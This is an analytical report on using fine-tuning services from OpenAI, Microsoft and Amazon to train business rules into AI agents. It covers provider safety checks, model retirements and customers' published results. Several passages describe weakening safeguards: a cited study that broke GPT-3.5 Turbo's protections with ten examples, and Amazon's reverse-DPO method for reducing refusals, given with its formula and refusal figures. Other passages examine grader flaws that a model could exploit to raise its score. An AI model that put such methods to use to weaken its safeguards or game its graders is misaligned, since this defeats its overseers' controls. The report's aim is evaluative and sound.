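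The variant is harder to define with Frontier Tuning, because the service produces tuned models, "skills", rules for coordinating the steps of a task, and software that runs the whole system. All of this stays inside what Microsoft calls the customer's compliance boundary, where the customer's data controls apply. The tuned models also inherit the customer's access permissions, so only people who could see the underlying data can use a model trained on it. These permissions restrict which staff can use a model, but they don't affect what it does for those who have access.

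While answering, Frontier Tuning also tries several models from Microsoft and OpenAI, some tuned and some not, and looks for the most promising way forward. This should worry a buyer who wants a trained restriction, because if only one of the models has learned the £500 rule, another could propose paying the £800. Microsoft doesn't say how the system would choose between them. It also says the system keeps learning from each interaction, so a retailer that tested it in March might have a somewhat different agent in June. The product may still be suitable for improving a personnel department's paperwork, but for a firm limit on payments the retailer would want a check outside the models.

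### What it costs to start

OpenAI charges for training time and for the tokens the model uses during reinforcement fine-tuning, but not for time spent in a queue or running safety tests. Microsoft automatically pauses training when the cost reaches $5,000, which limits the loss from a failed experiment.

Forge is a much bigger commitment. Amazon published no price at launch, but it told CNBC that the service would cost $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025). That equals 125 wrongly paid refunds of $800. A retailer that only wanted the £500 rule could hardly justify it, though a company that already wanted a model trained on its own research could add a restriction for relatively little extra money. Customers also have to request access and wait for an email from Amazon's Nova team confirming its approval,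 according to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*.

### What OpenAI checks

Providers have a good reason to inspect what customers train. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. The resulting model would help write malware and hate speech. GPT-3.5 Turbo is old now, but the title of the underlying paper warns providers that fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the customer doesn't intend it.

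OpenAI starts with the data. When a customer launches a job, automated screening examines the training and test files, and a file that passes can go into later jobs without another wait. After training, OpenAI tests the variant itself in 13 categories. They are:

- advice that breaks OpenAI's policies
- threatening harassment
- hate
- hate combined with threats
- sensitive data
- highly sensitive data
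- instructions for illicit acts
- propaganda
- instructions or encouragement for self-harm
- expressions of an intent to self-harm
- sexual content
- sexual content involving minors
- violence

Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many test answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the variant from deployment and tells the customer which category failed. The customer can then change the data and train again. OpenAI also screens the model it saves when a job is paused, so pausing doesn't avoid the checks. OpenAI's *Safety checks* refers to checks on all fine-tuned models, not only those trained with RFT.

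Since these are thresholds, a variant can presumably become somewhat worse in a category and still pass. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the figures.

The larger limitation for a buyer is that all 13 categories concern harmful content. The retailer could train one model that refers every refund above £500, another that pays £800 to anybody who asks, and a third that refers even the refund on the £80 kettle. All three should pass, because none of them produces hate, violence or propaganda. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations, and only those would test whether a restriction works.

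The safety checks can also block customers with harmless intentions. On OpenAI's developer forum, a customer in the thread *Fine-tuning blocked* reports that the screening rejected a file as unsafe, even though OpenAI's moderation model had flagged nothing in it and the same file had worked with GPT-3.5. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings, but the new model failed the safety tests that the first had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. We can't tell from two complaints how often such failures happen, but they suggest that a company shouldn't set a launch date that depends on passing the first time.

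The rejection message in the first thread matters more for restrictions. It said that the file had too many examples that broke OpenAI's usage policies, or that it was meant to produce outputs that would. A pharmacy that wants its agent to refuse questions about misusing medicines has to fill a training file with such questions. For preference tuning, it also has to write the bad answers that the model should avoid. An automated screen could easily mistake this for an attempt to train the model to give those answers. The refund rule avoids this problem only because paying someone £800 looks harmless.

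### What Microsoft and Amazon check

Microsoft's documentation from March 2025 describes a screening process for Azure fine-tuning similar to OpenAI's. Microsoft first checks the training data and fails the job if harmful material exceeds a set severity. The categories in the sample error message include hate and fairness, self-harm, and violence. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails this way. It then tests the fine-tuned model for harmful responses before making it available.

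Microsoft also applies filters outside the model. By default, they check the prompts and answers of text models on Foundry for risks including hateful, sexual or violent content and attempts to override the model's instructions. Customers can configure the filters separately for each deployment.

None of this tests for a breach of the customer's own policy, which is odd given how Microsoft sells fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* presents "policy-compliant outputs" as part of the real challenge in enterprise AI, and claims that fine-tuning will meet it because prompts do not change model behaviour. That reason is wrong, since prompts change behaviour without changing the weights. A buyer who accepts the claim will have to check compliance itself. Lee (2025) announced a preview feature that makes this somewhat easier by automatically evaluating an RFT model at each checkpoint, so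 a customer can at least watch its own scores during training.

Amazon's documented checks for Forge models come later, while the model is in use. On SageMaker, automated classifiers check user inputs and model outputs for harmful content, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. No human reads the conversations. If the classifiers find a likely violation of Amazon's terms, AWS may ask the customer to explain it and may suspend a customer who doesn't cooperate. A failed restriction would again go unnoticed unless it led to content that Amazon considers harmful.

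### Tightening and loosening

A customer who wants a stricter model doesn't need anyone's approval for the rule itself. The retailer could lower its limit to £50 or train its agent to refer every refund, and no provider's published checks would block either change. Loosening the provider's own safeguards is treated differently, and Amazon has a documented scheme for it.

In October 2025, AWS began letting organisations with approved business uses customise Amazon Nova's content moderation settings (*Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings*, 2025). A film company may need summaries of scripts full of swearing, and a security firm may want a sample phishing email for staff training, but Amazon's default safeguards can block both. Customers get access through their account manager.

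The scheme covers four areas: safety (including weapons and dangerous activities), sensitive content (including profanity and nudity), fairness (bias and culture), and security (malware). According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings*, customers can loosen the controls on security alone, on the other three areas together, or on all four. The film company therefore can't allow swearing without also loosening the safeguards on weapons. Some controls, including those that protect children and privacy, stay on for everybody.

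Amazon enforces its limits in two places. The core model is trained to refuse, and a separate "output model" checks its answers at runtime. For an approved customer, Amazon supplies an adapter that weakens the refusals, and it relaxes the output check for requests that use the resulting variant.

The training behind the adapter is direct preference optimisation with the preferences swapped. For each sensitive request, Amazon prepares a refusal, f, and a useful answer, t. In the standard form of the method, training reduces this quantity:

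loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(t)/p₀(t)) − ln(p(f)/p₀(f))])

Here p is the probability the model in training gives an answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gives it, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. The function σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start p and p₀ are equal, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the useful answer and halves that of the refusal, the bracket rises to 1.39 and the loss drops to 0.22.

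AWS calls this reverse DPO because Nova's original post-training had used the refusal as the preferred response. AWS scientists also tried an existing method that only pushes the model away from refusing, but it had little effect. Reverse DPO also pushes the model toward an alternative response, and its training accuracy approached 100% after about 30 steps.

In tests on Nova 2 Lite, the share of prompts that the model refused fell by at least half in every category:

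| Prompts | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team (written to provoke bad behaviour) | 98.1% | 47.0% |
| Fairness | 51.8% | 23.8% |
| Safety | 86.5% | 32.8% |
| Security | 91.6% | 45.7% |
| Sensitive content | 79.0% | 33.6% |

The adapter lowered the model's scores on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and coding by less than two percentage points, but it loosened refusals imprecisely. The model still refuses about a third of the safety prompts, while more than half of the red-team prompts now get through. AWS says that a customised model behaves identically to the original in areas the customer hasn't loosened. The published figures can't confirm this, because refusals fell in every category that Amazon measured. Amazon ran the tests on Nova 2 Lite, but its setup guide lists the scheme only for the older Nova Lite 1.0 and Pro 1.0.

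Tightening and loosening are therefore technically the same operation. If the retailer made the referral t and the £800 payout f, the same formula would train in its restriction. Amazon points customers to DPO recipes for their own unlearning experiments, so they can try to weaken Nova's refusals without its approval. A customer without approval would presumably still be subject to the output model, which Amazon relaxes only for approved variants. Amazon's strongest barrier to loosening is therefore an outside control.

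The providers' checks protect their own rules but not the buyer's. Nobody needs permission to train the £500 limit away. A carelessly written grader could remove it, as could a later job meant only to make the agent friendlier, and the resulting variant would pass every published check at all three companies. The retailer therefore has to decide who may start a training job and test every new variant on requests for large refunds that it has kept out of the training file. It needs many such requests, because an agent that pays out on 1% of them would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without a breach.

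## Which models customers may train, and how long the result lasts

A custom variant stops working when the provider retires its base model, even if the variant passes all its tests. OpenAI will shut down its last publicly trainable models, and the variants built on them, on 14 January 2027. Microsoft plans to keep variants of the same models running until October 2027. A buyer who wants a trained restriction needs to know how long the provider will run it and whether there will be another model to train afterwards.

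### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI closed its self-serve service in steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it shut out organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027.

A cautious company could easily have lost the right to train under the July step. Suppose the retailer trained its refund agent in March, then left it switched off from April to June while its lawyers reviewed the project. It could still have launched the agent in July, but it could not have trained a corrected version.

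Existing variants keep running until their base model's shutdown date. In its notice to customers, OpenAI describes this as when the base model is "deprecated", but it also uses that word for a model that still works but has a retirement date.

For reinforcement fine-tuning, that date has passed. OpenAI's *Model optimization* listed only o4-mini for RFT. According to its *Deprecations*, OpenAI announced on 22 April 2026 that o4-mini and its variants would shut down on 23 October. By mid-November o4-mini was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, so it presumably closed on schedule. OpenAI had released RFT for general use on 7 May 2025, so even a customer who trained a model that day got only about 17½ months of use from it.

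That left GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which customers could train with supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI still listed for training on images. On 14 October OpenAI announced that it would shut down all three on 14 January 2027. Active customers can still train a GPT-4.1 variant until 6 January, but a model they finish that day will run for only eight days.

The October notice also gave customers only three months. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement, and it cites no such concern in its schedule.

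OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date if they arrange dedicated capacity with its sales team. OpenAI doesn't publish a price or mention fine-tuned variants in the offer, so the retailer would need a written agreement that covered its own variant.

Otherwise, OpenAI recommends replacing o4-mini with GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-4.1 with GPT-6 Luna, but it doesn't list either replacement as available for customer training. The retailer's agent would move to a newer model that hadn't been trained on the retailer's refund cases.

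### The reason OpenAI gave, and the objections

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers. The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that prompt-based approaches were "cheaper and faster", and that fewer uses now required fine-tuning. It also said it would add no new models or features during the wind-down. Only a year earlier, OpenAI had compared fine-tuning to a tailored suit in its advice to businesses.

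OpenAI's explanation is plausible for much of what customers were doing. Its guide recommends supervised fine-tuning for producing content in a specific format and for correcting failures to follow instructions. If a newer model can follow formats and instructions without training, many customers have no reason to pay for training. Such a model might also follow the £500 rule better, but OpenAI's explanation concerns ordinary instructions and formats, and a refund agent has to follow the rule while a customer argues against it.

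Cost to OpenAI may have mattered too, though this rests on two outsiders' opinions. Rinat Abdullin, who founded the AI consultancy BitGN, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users. A customer on OpenAI's forum guessed that the company lacked spare computing power.

Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, says a few companies such as Cursor and Cognition are training models more than ever, with their own specialists and hardware. He says everyone else has moved on to improving the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Arize benefits from that second kind of work, as does Tessl, which published Sawers's article. Still, if Voss is right, an ordinary retailer that wants to train one rule into a model is among the customers losing the tools to do so.

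Customers objected to the closure. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer with some GPT-4.1 mini variants asked whether the money and computing spent on them would be lost, and complained that the choice of trainable models had already been narrow. Another said that OpenAI's new models had brought large price increases in 2026, which weakens the argument that customers can cheaply switch to them. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer accepted that the closure might save OpenAI money but felt that it removed much of the company's appeal.

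The customer in *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini* had a problem closer to the retailer's. They wanted to use RFT to make a model behave in a certain way, found that only o4-mini was available, and asked for an alternative. The reply was that both o4-mini and fine-tuning would be unavailable by the end of the year.

Some customers had anticipated the problem. In the discussion *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, one asked what would happen to GPT-4o variants, given that GPT-5 couldn't be fine-tuned. Others replied that OpenAI had announced the model's retirement only from ChatGPT and had no plans to remove it from the API (the service that business software uses). That was true at the time, but it didn't help customers decide whether to train another variant.

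### Longer support at Microsoft

Microsoft sells training on some of the same OpenAI models, but it sets an earlier end date for training than for deployment. Lee announced the first extension, for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in 2025, explaining that some customers could not retrain and evaluate a replacement in the few months left. In February 2026, Microsoft gave existing customers a longer training period (davevoutila, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). According to that post, hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through variants of the two models.

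Under the schedule Microsoft published in June 2026, the standard o4-mini retires on 16 October 2026. Existing customers can keep training it until at least 16 April 2027, and their variants can run until 16 October 2027, almost a year after OpenAI's own o4-mini variants stopped. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o follow the same pattern, with dates a few days earlier in the month.

Microsoft has also postponed the date when it will stop running GPT-4o variants. In February it planned to stop on 31 March 2027, but by June it had changed this to 1 October. The dates could change again, so buyers should check them before each training job.

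These extensions don't help new customers, who lose the right to train a model when its standard version retires. On the June schedule, a retailer that moved from OpenAI to Microsoft in December 2026 would be two months too late to train o4-mini. For base models close to retirement, Microsoft identifies existing customers by subscription, and a new subscription doesn't inherit access from another one in the same company. If Microsoft applies that rule to fine-tuning, a department with a new subscription might be unable to train a model that another department in the same company can.

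Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Foundry* (2025) announced the general availability of RFT on o4-mini in autumn 2025. In April 2026, when the standard o4-mini model had six months left before retirement, Microsoft let customers start training from more than 13 regions at lower rates.

Lee announced RFT for GPT-5, the newer option, in late 2025, including a form that lets the model call tools while it reasons. That form would suit the retailer, whose rule is about a tool call. On 30 May 2026, Microsoft moved the service from preview to "gated" general availability, which comes with a service-level agreement but still requires approval, according to its monthly update (Microsoft, 2026). In June, Microsoft's guide to the service described access as invitation-only.

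A customer invited to fine-tune GPT-5 would still need to ask how long its variant would last. Microsoft plans to retire the standard GPT-5 on 6 February 2027, and its general rule is that training continues at least until then. Fine-tuned versions of the other models get a further year after the standard model retires, but Microsoft's June schedule gives no dates for fine-tuned versions of GPT-5.

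### How old the trainable models are

Customers have mostly been training models that were no longer the best on sale. The table compares each trainable OpenAI model with GPT-5.5, the newest main model on Microsoft's June 2026 schedule. Release dates are the companies' version dates, which for GPT-5.5 is 24 April 2026. The final columns show when variants stop working, according to OpenAI's schedules and Microsoft's June schedule.

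| Base model | Released | Training method | Months behind GPT-5.5 | Variants stop at OpenAI | Variants stop at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | SFT | 21 | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | SFT, DPO | 20½ | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 April 2025 | SFT, DPO | 12 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
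| GPT-4.1 nano | 14 April 2025 | SFT, DPO | 12 | 23 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | RFT | 12 | 23 October 2026 | 16 October 2027 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | RFT, by invitation at Microsoft | 8½ | Not publicly offered | No date listed |

The gap between the models on sale and those customers could train soon widened. The newest OpenAI model in Microsoft's June list of trainable models was GPT-5. By the end of July Microsoft was selling GPT-5.6, which it had launched in all 28 of its existing global regions. By November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6 models as replacements for GPT-4.1.

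A buyer therefore has to choose between an older model that has learned its rule and a newer one that hasn't. The newer model may be better at reading a confusing order history or noticing that a customer has split a refund in two. If so, a retailer that keeps the older model for its trained restriction gives up some of the skill that helps an agent apply it.

An older model is also closer to retirement when the customer starts training it. On Microsoft's schedule, the standard versions of GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5 retire 18 months after release, while those of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 retire after 12. If Microsoft opened one of these newer models for training six months after release, the customer would have six months of use before the standard version retired, and would then need an extension to keep using the model.

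Amazon's offering is harder to compare by age. Amazon launched RFT on Bedrock with Nova 2 Lite, one of the smaller models in its range, so customers had to accept a smaller model as well as any disadvantage from its age. Sawers adds that in May 2026 Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini, and Amazon still offered it for Anthropic's Claude.

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* also lists four open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for others to run: Ministral 3B, Qwen 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Microsoft offers only supervised fine-tuning on them, in preview. But the retailer could download one of these models and train it on its own machines. No provider could then retire the variant, and the £500 rule would last as long as the retailer was willing to run and maintain an ageing model.

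### What a retirement destroys

Microsoft returns the error "410 Gone" for every request to a retired base model. If a retired variant fails in the same way, the refund agent stops working altogether, which is easy to notice. But an engineer in a hurry might restore the service by switching to a current model's identifier, which would also remove the £500 rule.

Customers can't move the trained behaviour to the new model. Microsoft trains variants with LoRA, and the added numbers BA work only with the table W they were trained on. Another model's tables are often different sizes, and even where the sizes match, the numbers in them do different things. Adding the old BA to them would change the new model's behaviour in ways nobody had trained.

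Microsoft lets customers start a new training job from an earlier variant of an OpenAI model, so the retailer could lower its limit from £500 to £400 without repeating all the previous training. This option ends when the base model retires, because the earlier variant retires too.

The training file can be reused with another provider after some changes of format. Preparing its awkward cases around £500 probably took longer than the training itself. A grader written in code can also be reused if the new service presents tool calls in the same way.

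A grader that relies on another model is less durable. In June, Microsoft's RFT guide listed GPT-4o and o3-mini as judges, but its retirement schedule listed o3-mini for August and GPT-4o for October. Microsoft may keep old models available for grading. If it replaces them, the retailer will have to check that the new judge detects a promise of money as reliably as the old one.

The retailer also needs its own copies of everything. OpenAI made its evaluation tools read-only on 31 October 2026, scheduled them to close on 30 November, and advised customers to move to another product, Promptfoo. A company that kept its only refund tests there could have lost the evidence that its variant worked and the means to test a successor.

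The successor needs a full test because it may fail in different cases from the old model. The old agent might have struggled with customers who claimed to be staff, so the retailer filled its training file with examples of them. The new model might handle those well but pay out when a customer sends a long, muddled account of three orders. OpenAI recommends running representative requests through both models and comparing their outputs, speed and cost. The retailer should also compare how many breaches each model commits. It should collect the old variant's answers before the shutdown, because it can't run that model afterwards.

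If there is no suitable model to train, the retailer has to enforce the rule another way. A check on the refund tool call can stay in place whichever model makes the request.

### Five variants on an 18-month cycle

Suppose the retailer grows and has five custom variants, for refunds, deliveries, complaints, warranties and suppliers. If each lasts 18 months, the retailer has to replace about 3.3 a year (5 × 12 / 18), or ten every three years.

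The work per replacement depends on the company, but modest assumptions give a rough total. One employee spends three weeks on each replacement, updating the cases and graders, training the model and reading its answers. Each replacement takes two training runs, because the first rarely comes out right, and each run costs $5,000, the amount at which Microsoft pauses a job. The retailer tests the result of each run on 600 conversations, half of them about cases the restriction covers.

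| How long a variant lasts | Replacements a year | Staff time | Training cost | Test conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 | 15 weeks | $50,000 | 6,000 |
| 18 months | 3.3 | 10 weeks | $33,000 | 4,000 |
| 24 months | 2.5 | 7.5 weeks | $25,000 | 3,000 |

The 24-month row roughly matches the period an early o4-mini customer at Microsoft could get, from general availability in autumn 2025 to the final date in October 2027. Microsoft's extra year of support would therefore save this group about two and a half weeks of work a year compared with the 18-month cycle.

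These totals leave out hosting. Microsoft charges by the hour for each deployed variant, whether or not anyone uses it, so running the old and new versions side by side during testing costs extra. Microsoft also deletes a deployment that receives no requests for more than 15 days. It keeps the trained model, which the customer can deploy again, but a backup variant may not be ready when the group needs it.

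A large company could manage all of this, but the yearly average understates the workload at its peak, because variants on the same base model retire together. If the group had trained all five on GPT-4.1 at OpenAI, it would have received notice on 14 October 2026 and had 92 days, or about 13 weeks, to replace them. At three weeks each, one employee would need 15 weeks. With the six months that OpenAI's policy promises, the same employee could have finished with more than two months to spare, provided there was another model to train.

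## What buyers have actually trained

Nearly all the results companies have published from training models are about improving performance on a task. Of the twenty cases described here, seventeen had that aim, two taught a model to apply rules to other people's posts, and one made a model refuse less often. None taught a model to refuse, escalate or stay within its authority, as the retailer wants its refund agent to do.

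Most of the twenty come from vendors' announcements, which feature customers who had good results and agreed to be quoted, so they are not a random sample. Two of the twenty are the vendors' own departments.

VentureBeat's report on the launch of RFT listed safety rules and internal policy compliance among the things a company could train for. Of the early customers in the article, only SafetyKit was training a model on safety rules, and it moderates content from other sources.

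### Better performance at a task

The most detailed accounts are in OpenAI's *Libraries*, a long file that collects the company's guides for developers. It covers eight early users of RFT, and seven of them wanted a model that was right more often:

- Accordance wanted better tax analysis.
- Ambience, which makes software for clinicians, wanted the right diagnosis code out of about 70,000.
- Harvey wanted the passages in a legal document that bear on a question.
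- Thomson Reuters wanted better review, comparison and summaries of legal documents.
- Milo wanted to turn parents' messages and school newsletters into correct calendar entries.
- Runloop wanted working code for the payment company Stripe's software.
- ChipStack wanted a model to work out which signals to connect when engineers test a chip design.

The table below gives the main published figures from these and other customers. Absolute figures are scores or point differences between scores, while relative figures are changes as a share of the starting score.

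| Case | Who measured it | Baseline | Result | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accordance, tax analysis | Accordance | Unnamed base models | 38.89% better | Not stated |
| Ambience, diagnosis codes | Ambience | o3-mini, 0.39 | 0.57 | Absolute |
| Harvey, finding passages | Harvey | 0.563 | 0.6765 | Absolute |
| Milo, hardest schedules | Milo | 0.46 | 0.71 | Absolute |
| ChipStack, chip signals | ChipStack | o1-mini and o3-mini | About 12 points better | Absolute |
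| Runloop, Stripe code | Runloop | o3-mini | 12% better | Not stated |
| SafetyKit, moderation | SafetyKit | 86% | 90% | Absolute |
| Salesforce, business tasks | AWS | Base model | Up to 73% better | Not stated |
| DraftWise, legal search | Not stated | Not stated | 30% better | Not stated |
| Microsoft's personnel agent | Microsoft | 13% | 87% | Absolute |

The customers appear to have run most of these tests themselves, and OpenAI mentions no outside check of the results in its guide.

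Ambience's result is the most informative because it includes the starting score and a human comparison. On a test set of several hundred patient visits, o3-mini scored 0.39 before training and 0.57 after, while physicians scored 0.45. The gain can therefore be reported as 12 points over physicians, 18 points over the untrained model, or 46% relative to the untrained model. OpenAI says this removes roughly a quarter of physicians' coding errors. If the score is the share of codes that were right, physicians got 55% wrong and the trained model got 43% wrong, a reduction closer to a fifth.

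A buyer can learn much less from Accordance's 38.89% improvement, which could mean a score rose from 0.36 to 0.50 or from 0.54 to 0.75. Accordance's own tax experts judged the answers, which is reassuring about the quality of the marking, but a company deciding whether to trust the model would still need to know how often it was wrong.

In Amazon's announcement, a Salesforce executive says the gain of "up to 73%" was measured in AWS's benchmarking and that Salesforce anticipates using RFT to extend what it already does with supervised fine-tuning. So AWS, the seller, ran the test, and Salesforce had not yet committed to the product. "Up to" suggests that 73% was the best of several results. The figure is probably relative, since a gain of 73 percentage points would require the base model to have scored 27% or less.

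malenaLS (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Together*, a post on Microsoft's blog, credits RFT with contributing to DraftWise's 30% improvement in search results for drafting and reviewing contracts. The post also describes a clinical agent from Oracle Health that runs on fine-tuned GPT-4o mini models and answers in under 800 milliseconds. Speed matters in a consulting room, but it reveals nothing about what the agent declines to do.

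The most dramatic figure in the table is for successful task completion by Microsoft's own personnel agent. It comes from Nathalie D'Hers, the executive in charge of employee experience, who says her team worked with the product teams "until the results were undeniable". Microsoft doesn't describe the test or say how many tasks it included. Frontier Tuning also changes the software around the model, so training may account for only part of the improvement.

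Task completion could be a misleading measure for a buyer who wants restraint. Suppose an employee reports harassment to the personnel agent, which correctly passes the complaint to a person. If the test's designer doesn't count that as a completed task, an agent that tries to handle the complaint alone could score higher.

Microsoft's other named customers have published plans and praise but no scores. The accounting firm EY is tuning an advisory agent that it plans to give to 75,000 tax professionals. The education company Pearson says that tuning made the feedback from its Communication Coach clearer and closer to Pearson's learning science. Both companies want a model to work as their experts do. EY's tax advisers presumably have limits on what they may tell a client, but EY doesn't mention teaching the model any of them.

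Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* also reports tuning a model to an unnamed organisation's "exacting enterprise standards", which could well include restrictions. But the published measure is a win rate, or how often judges preferred the model's answer to another model's. An agent can win most comparisons and still occasionally do something its owner has forbidden.

Amazon's own retail arm has tried the deeper kind of training. In the conference talk that Kazuya posted, an Amazon product manager says the retailer trained an early Nova checkpoint on shopping data, and the resulting model beat the retailer's existing production model by about 10% on a test of shopping knowledge. That result supports Amazon's claim that starting from an early checkpoint helps a model learn a subject.

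At least one company other than the big vendors has tested RFT. TensorZero's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* compares RFT with an o4-mini that wasn't fine-tuned and a supervised fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on data extraction, coding and customer service. TensorZero calls the results "complicated". RFT cost $100 an hour, which TensorZero puts at 100 to 700 times the cost of supervised fine-tuning. The customer-service task, in which the model uses tools, is the most like the retailer's task. But the comparison with GPT-4.1 mini changes both the model and the training method, so it can't isolate the effect of RFT.

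### What the published graders reward

ChipStack's case comes closest to showing that RFT can teach a model to refrain from an action. A component for testing chips can have hundreds of optional signals, and engineers should leave most of them unconnected. According to OpenAI, the model became much better at recognising when not to connect a signal after training on fewer than 50 examples.

The grader that OpenAI prints with the case shows how that could happen. It calculates an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's choices that were right) with recall (the share of the right choices that the model made):

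F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a design needs four connections. A model that makes only those four scores 1. A model that makes the same four and adds four unnecessary ones has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.67. Leaving out the unnecessary connections raises the score by a third of a point, and training can reinforce this behavior.

But this grader can't reward a model for doing nothing. If the correct answer is an empty list, the code sets recall to 0 and returns 0 for every answer, including the empty list. Because all answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that case.

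Harvey's published grader has the same gap, which conflicts with Harvey's own prompt. Under the prompt, the model should return an empty list if no passage is relevant, but the grader returns 0 whenever the reference list is empty, so the model is never rewarded for correctly returning an empty list. Harvey may have kept such cases out of its training file, or OpenAI may have simplified the code for publication.

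Harvey's prompt also forbids paraphrase and requires the model to copy passages exactly. Strictly speaking, this is a restriction on the model's own conduct. The grader enforces it weakly because it measures text similarity. A 200-character sentence copied without the word "not" still gets a similarity of 0.99. OpenAI says that one misquoted sentence can change the outcome of a legal task.

Harvey reports that F1 rose and that the trained model won or tied 93% of comparisons with GPT-4o. It doesn't report how often the model paraphrased before and after training, so this case counts as a performance improvement.

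Runloop's grader contains a different mistake, which a buyer with a restriction should avoid copying. It first scores the layout of the answer, which should have a plan followed by code. If the layout isn't perfect, the grader returns the layout score without scoring the code. Otherwise, it returns the average of the layout score and the code score.

An answer with a stray sentence between its plan and its code therefore gets 0.8 however bad the code is, while a correctly laid-out answer with entirely wrong code gets 0.5. A model whose code passes fewer than 60% of the checks can score higher by adding the stray sentence. Runloop also measured its 12% improvement with the two scores combined, so better layout could account for some of it.

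If the retailer adapted this grader, the new version might score the format of the agent's reply first and check the refund tool call only when the format was perfect. An agent that paid out £800 in a badly formatted message would then get 0.8. The grader has to check for the breach on every answer, and it should do so first.

If the retailer used F1 to compare the agent's payments with a reference list, every large refund would have an empty reference list, and a correct agent would score 0. The retailer can avoid this too by giving full marks when the agent correctly makes no payments or, better, by treating the referral as an action the agent has to take.

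### Rules for other people's material

SafetyKit and Reddit both trained models on rules, so their cases are the easiest to mistake for trained restrictions.

SafetyKit, which sells moderation to other companies, used RFT to raise o3-mini's F1 score from 86% to 90%. F1 combines missed violations and innocent posts wrongly flagged, so the gain could come from a drop in either one or both.

SafetyKit, whose business is applying rules, relies on written instructions for much of its work instead of training a model for every rule. According to OpenAI, it sends each piece of content to an agent built for one kind of risk, such as scams or illegal products. GPT-4.1 handles much of the volume by following detailed policies in its instructions, while RFT improves accuracy on complex policies.

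One of SafetyKit's clients is among the world's largest AI chatbot companies. If the client also passes its chatbot's replies through SafetyKit's model, that model acts as an outside control on the chatbot. The retailer could likewise tune a small model to spot promises of money in the refund agent's messages and block them before they reach the shopper. The retailer's rule would then be trained into the small model's weights rather than those of the refund agent it restricts.

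Reddit used Amazon's Nova Forge to build a moderation model. Reddit's chief technology officer, Chris Slowe, says in Amazon's announcement that the company is replacing several models with a single, more accurate one. According to the summary of the conference talk, Reddit's Rosa Català said that precision rose by 26 percentage points and missed threats fell by 25%. The summary is machine-generated, so the exact figures may be inaccurate.

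These figures are more useful than a single F1 score because they separate false alarms from missed threats, although the first is an absolute change and the second a relative one. Precision can't exceed 100%, so Reddit's earlier precision was at most 74%, and at least a quarter of what the system flagged was harmless. A 25% reduction in missed threats would turn 200 misses into 150. That is worthwhile for a site with human moderators and users who report posts, but the same reduction in a refund agent's wrongful payouts would still leave it useless as a safeguard.

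### Custom models built with the developer

A large customer can also negotiate with a developer to do some or all of the training. The two partners that OpenAI has described in most detail asked for models with expertise rather than restrictions. Such an arrangement could also suit a company with unusual restrictions, since the developer's researchers could help train those restrictions into the model.

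OpenAI worked with SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, to improve its customer service by fine-tuning GPT-4 on telecoms conversations in Korean, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Announces New Fine-Tuning Features, Expands Custom Model Program*. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands fine-tuning offering and believes in custom AI models for businesses* reports that this took several weeks and that the fine-tuned model's satisfaction score was 4.5 out of 5, up from 3.6 for standard GPT-4. Both scores come from OpenAI.

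A high satisfaction score doesn't show that an agent keeps to its limits. If shoppers rated the retailer's agent, the ones who got £800 straight away would probably give it a 5.

Before RFT was available, Harvey had OpenAI build it a model for American case law. OpenAI reported an 83% increase in factual answers. If that increase is relative, as it probably is, standard GPT-4 was factual at most about 55% of the time on the same test. The Decoder notes that OpenAI was also an investor in Harvey. Both companies therefore had a reason to publicise the result.

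Harvey had OpenAI add knowledge of the law to a model. As a result, the model invents fewer court cases, which makes it safer for lawyers to use. No figure shows whether it declines to answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

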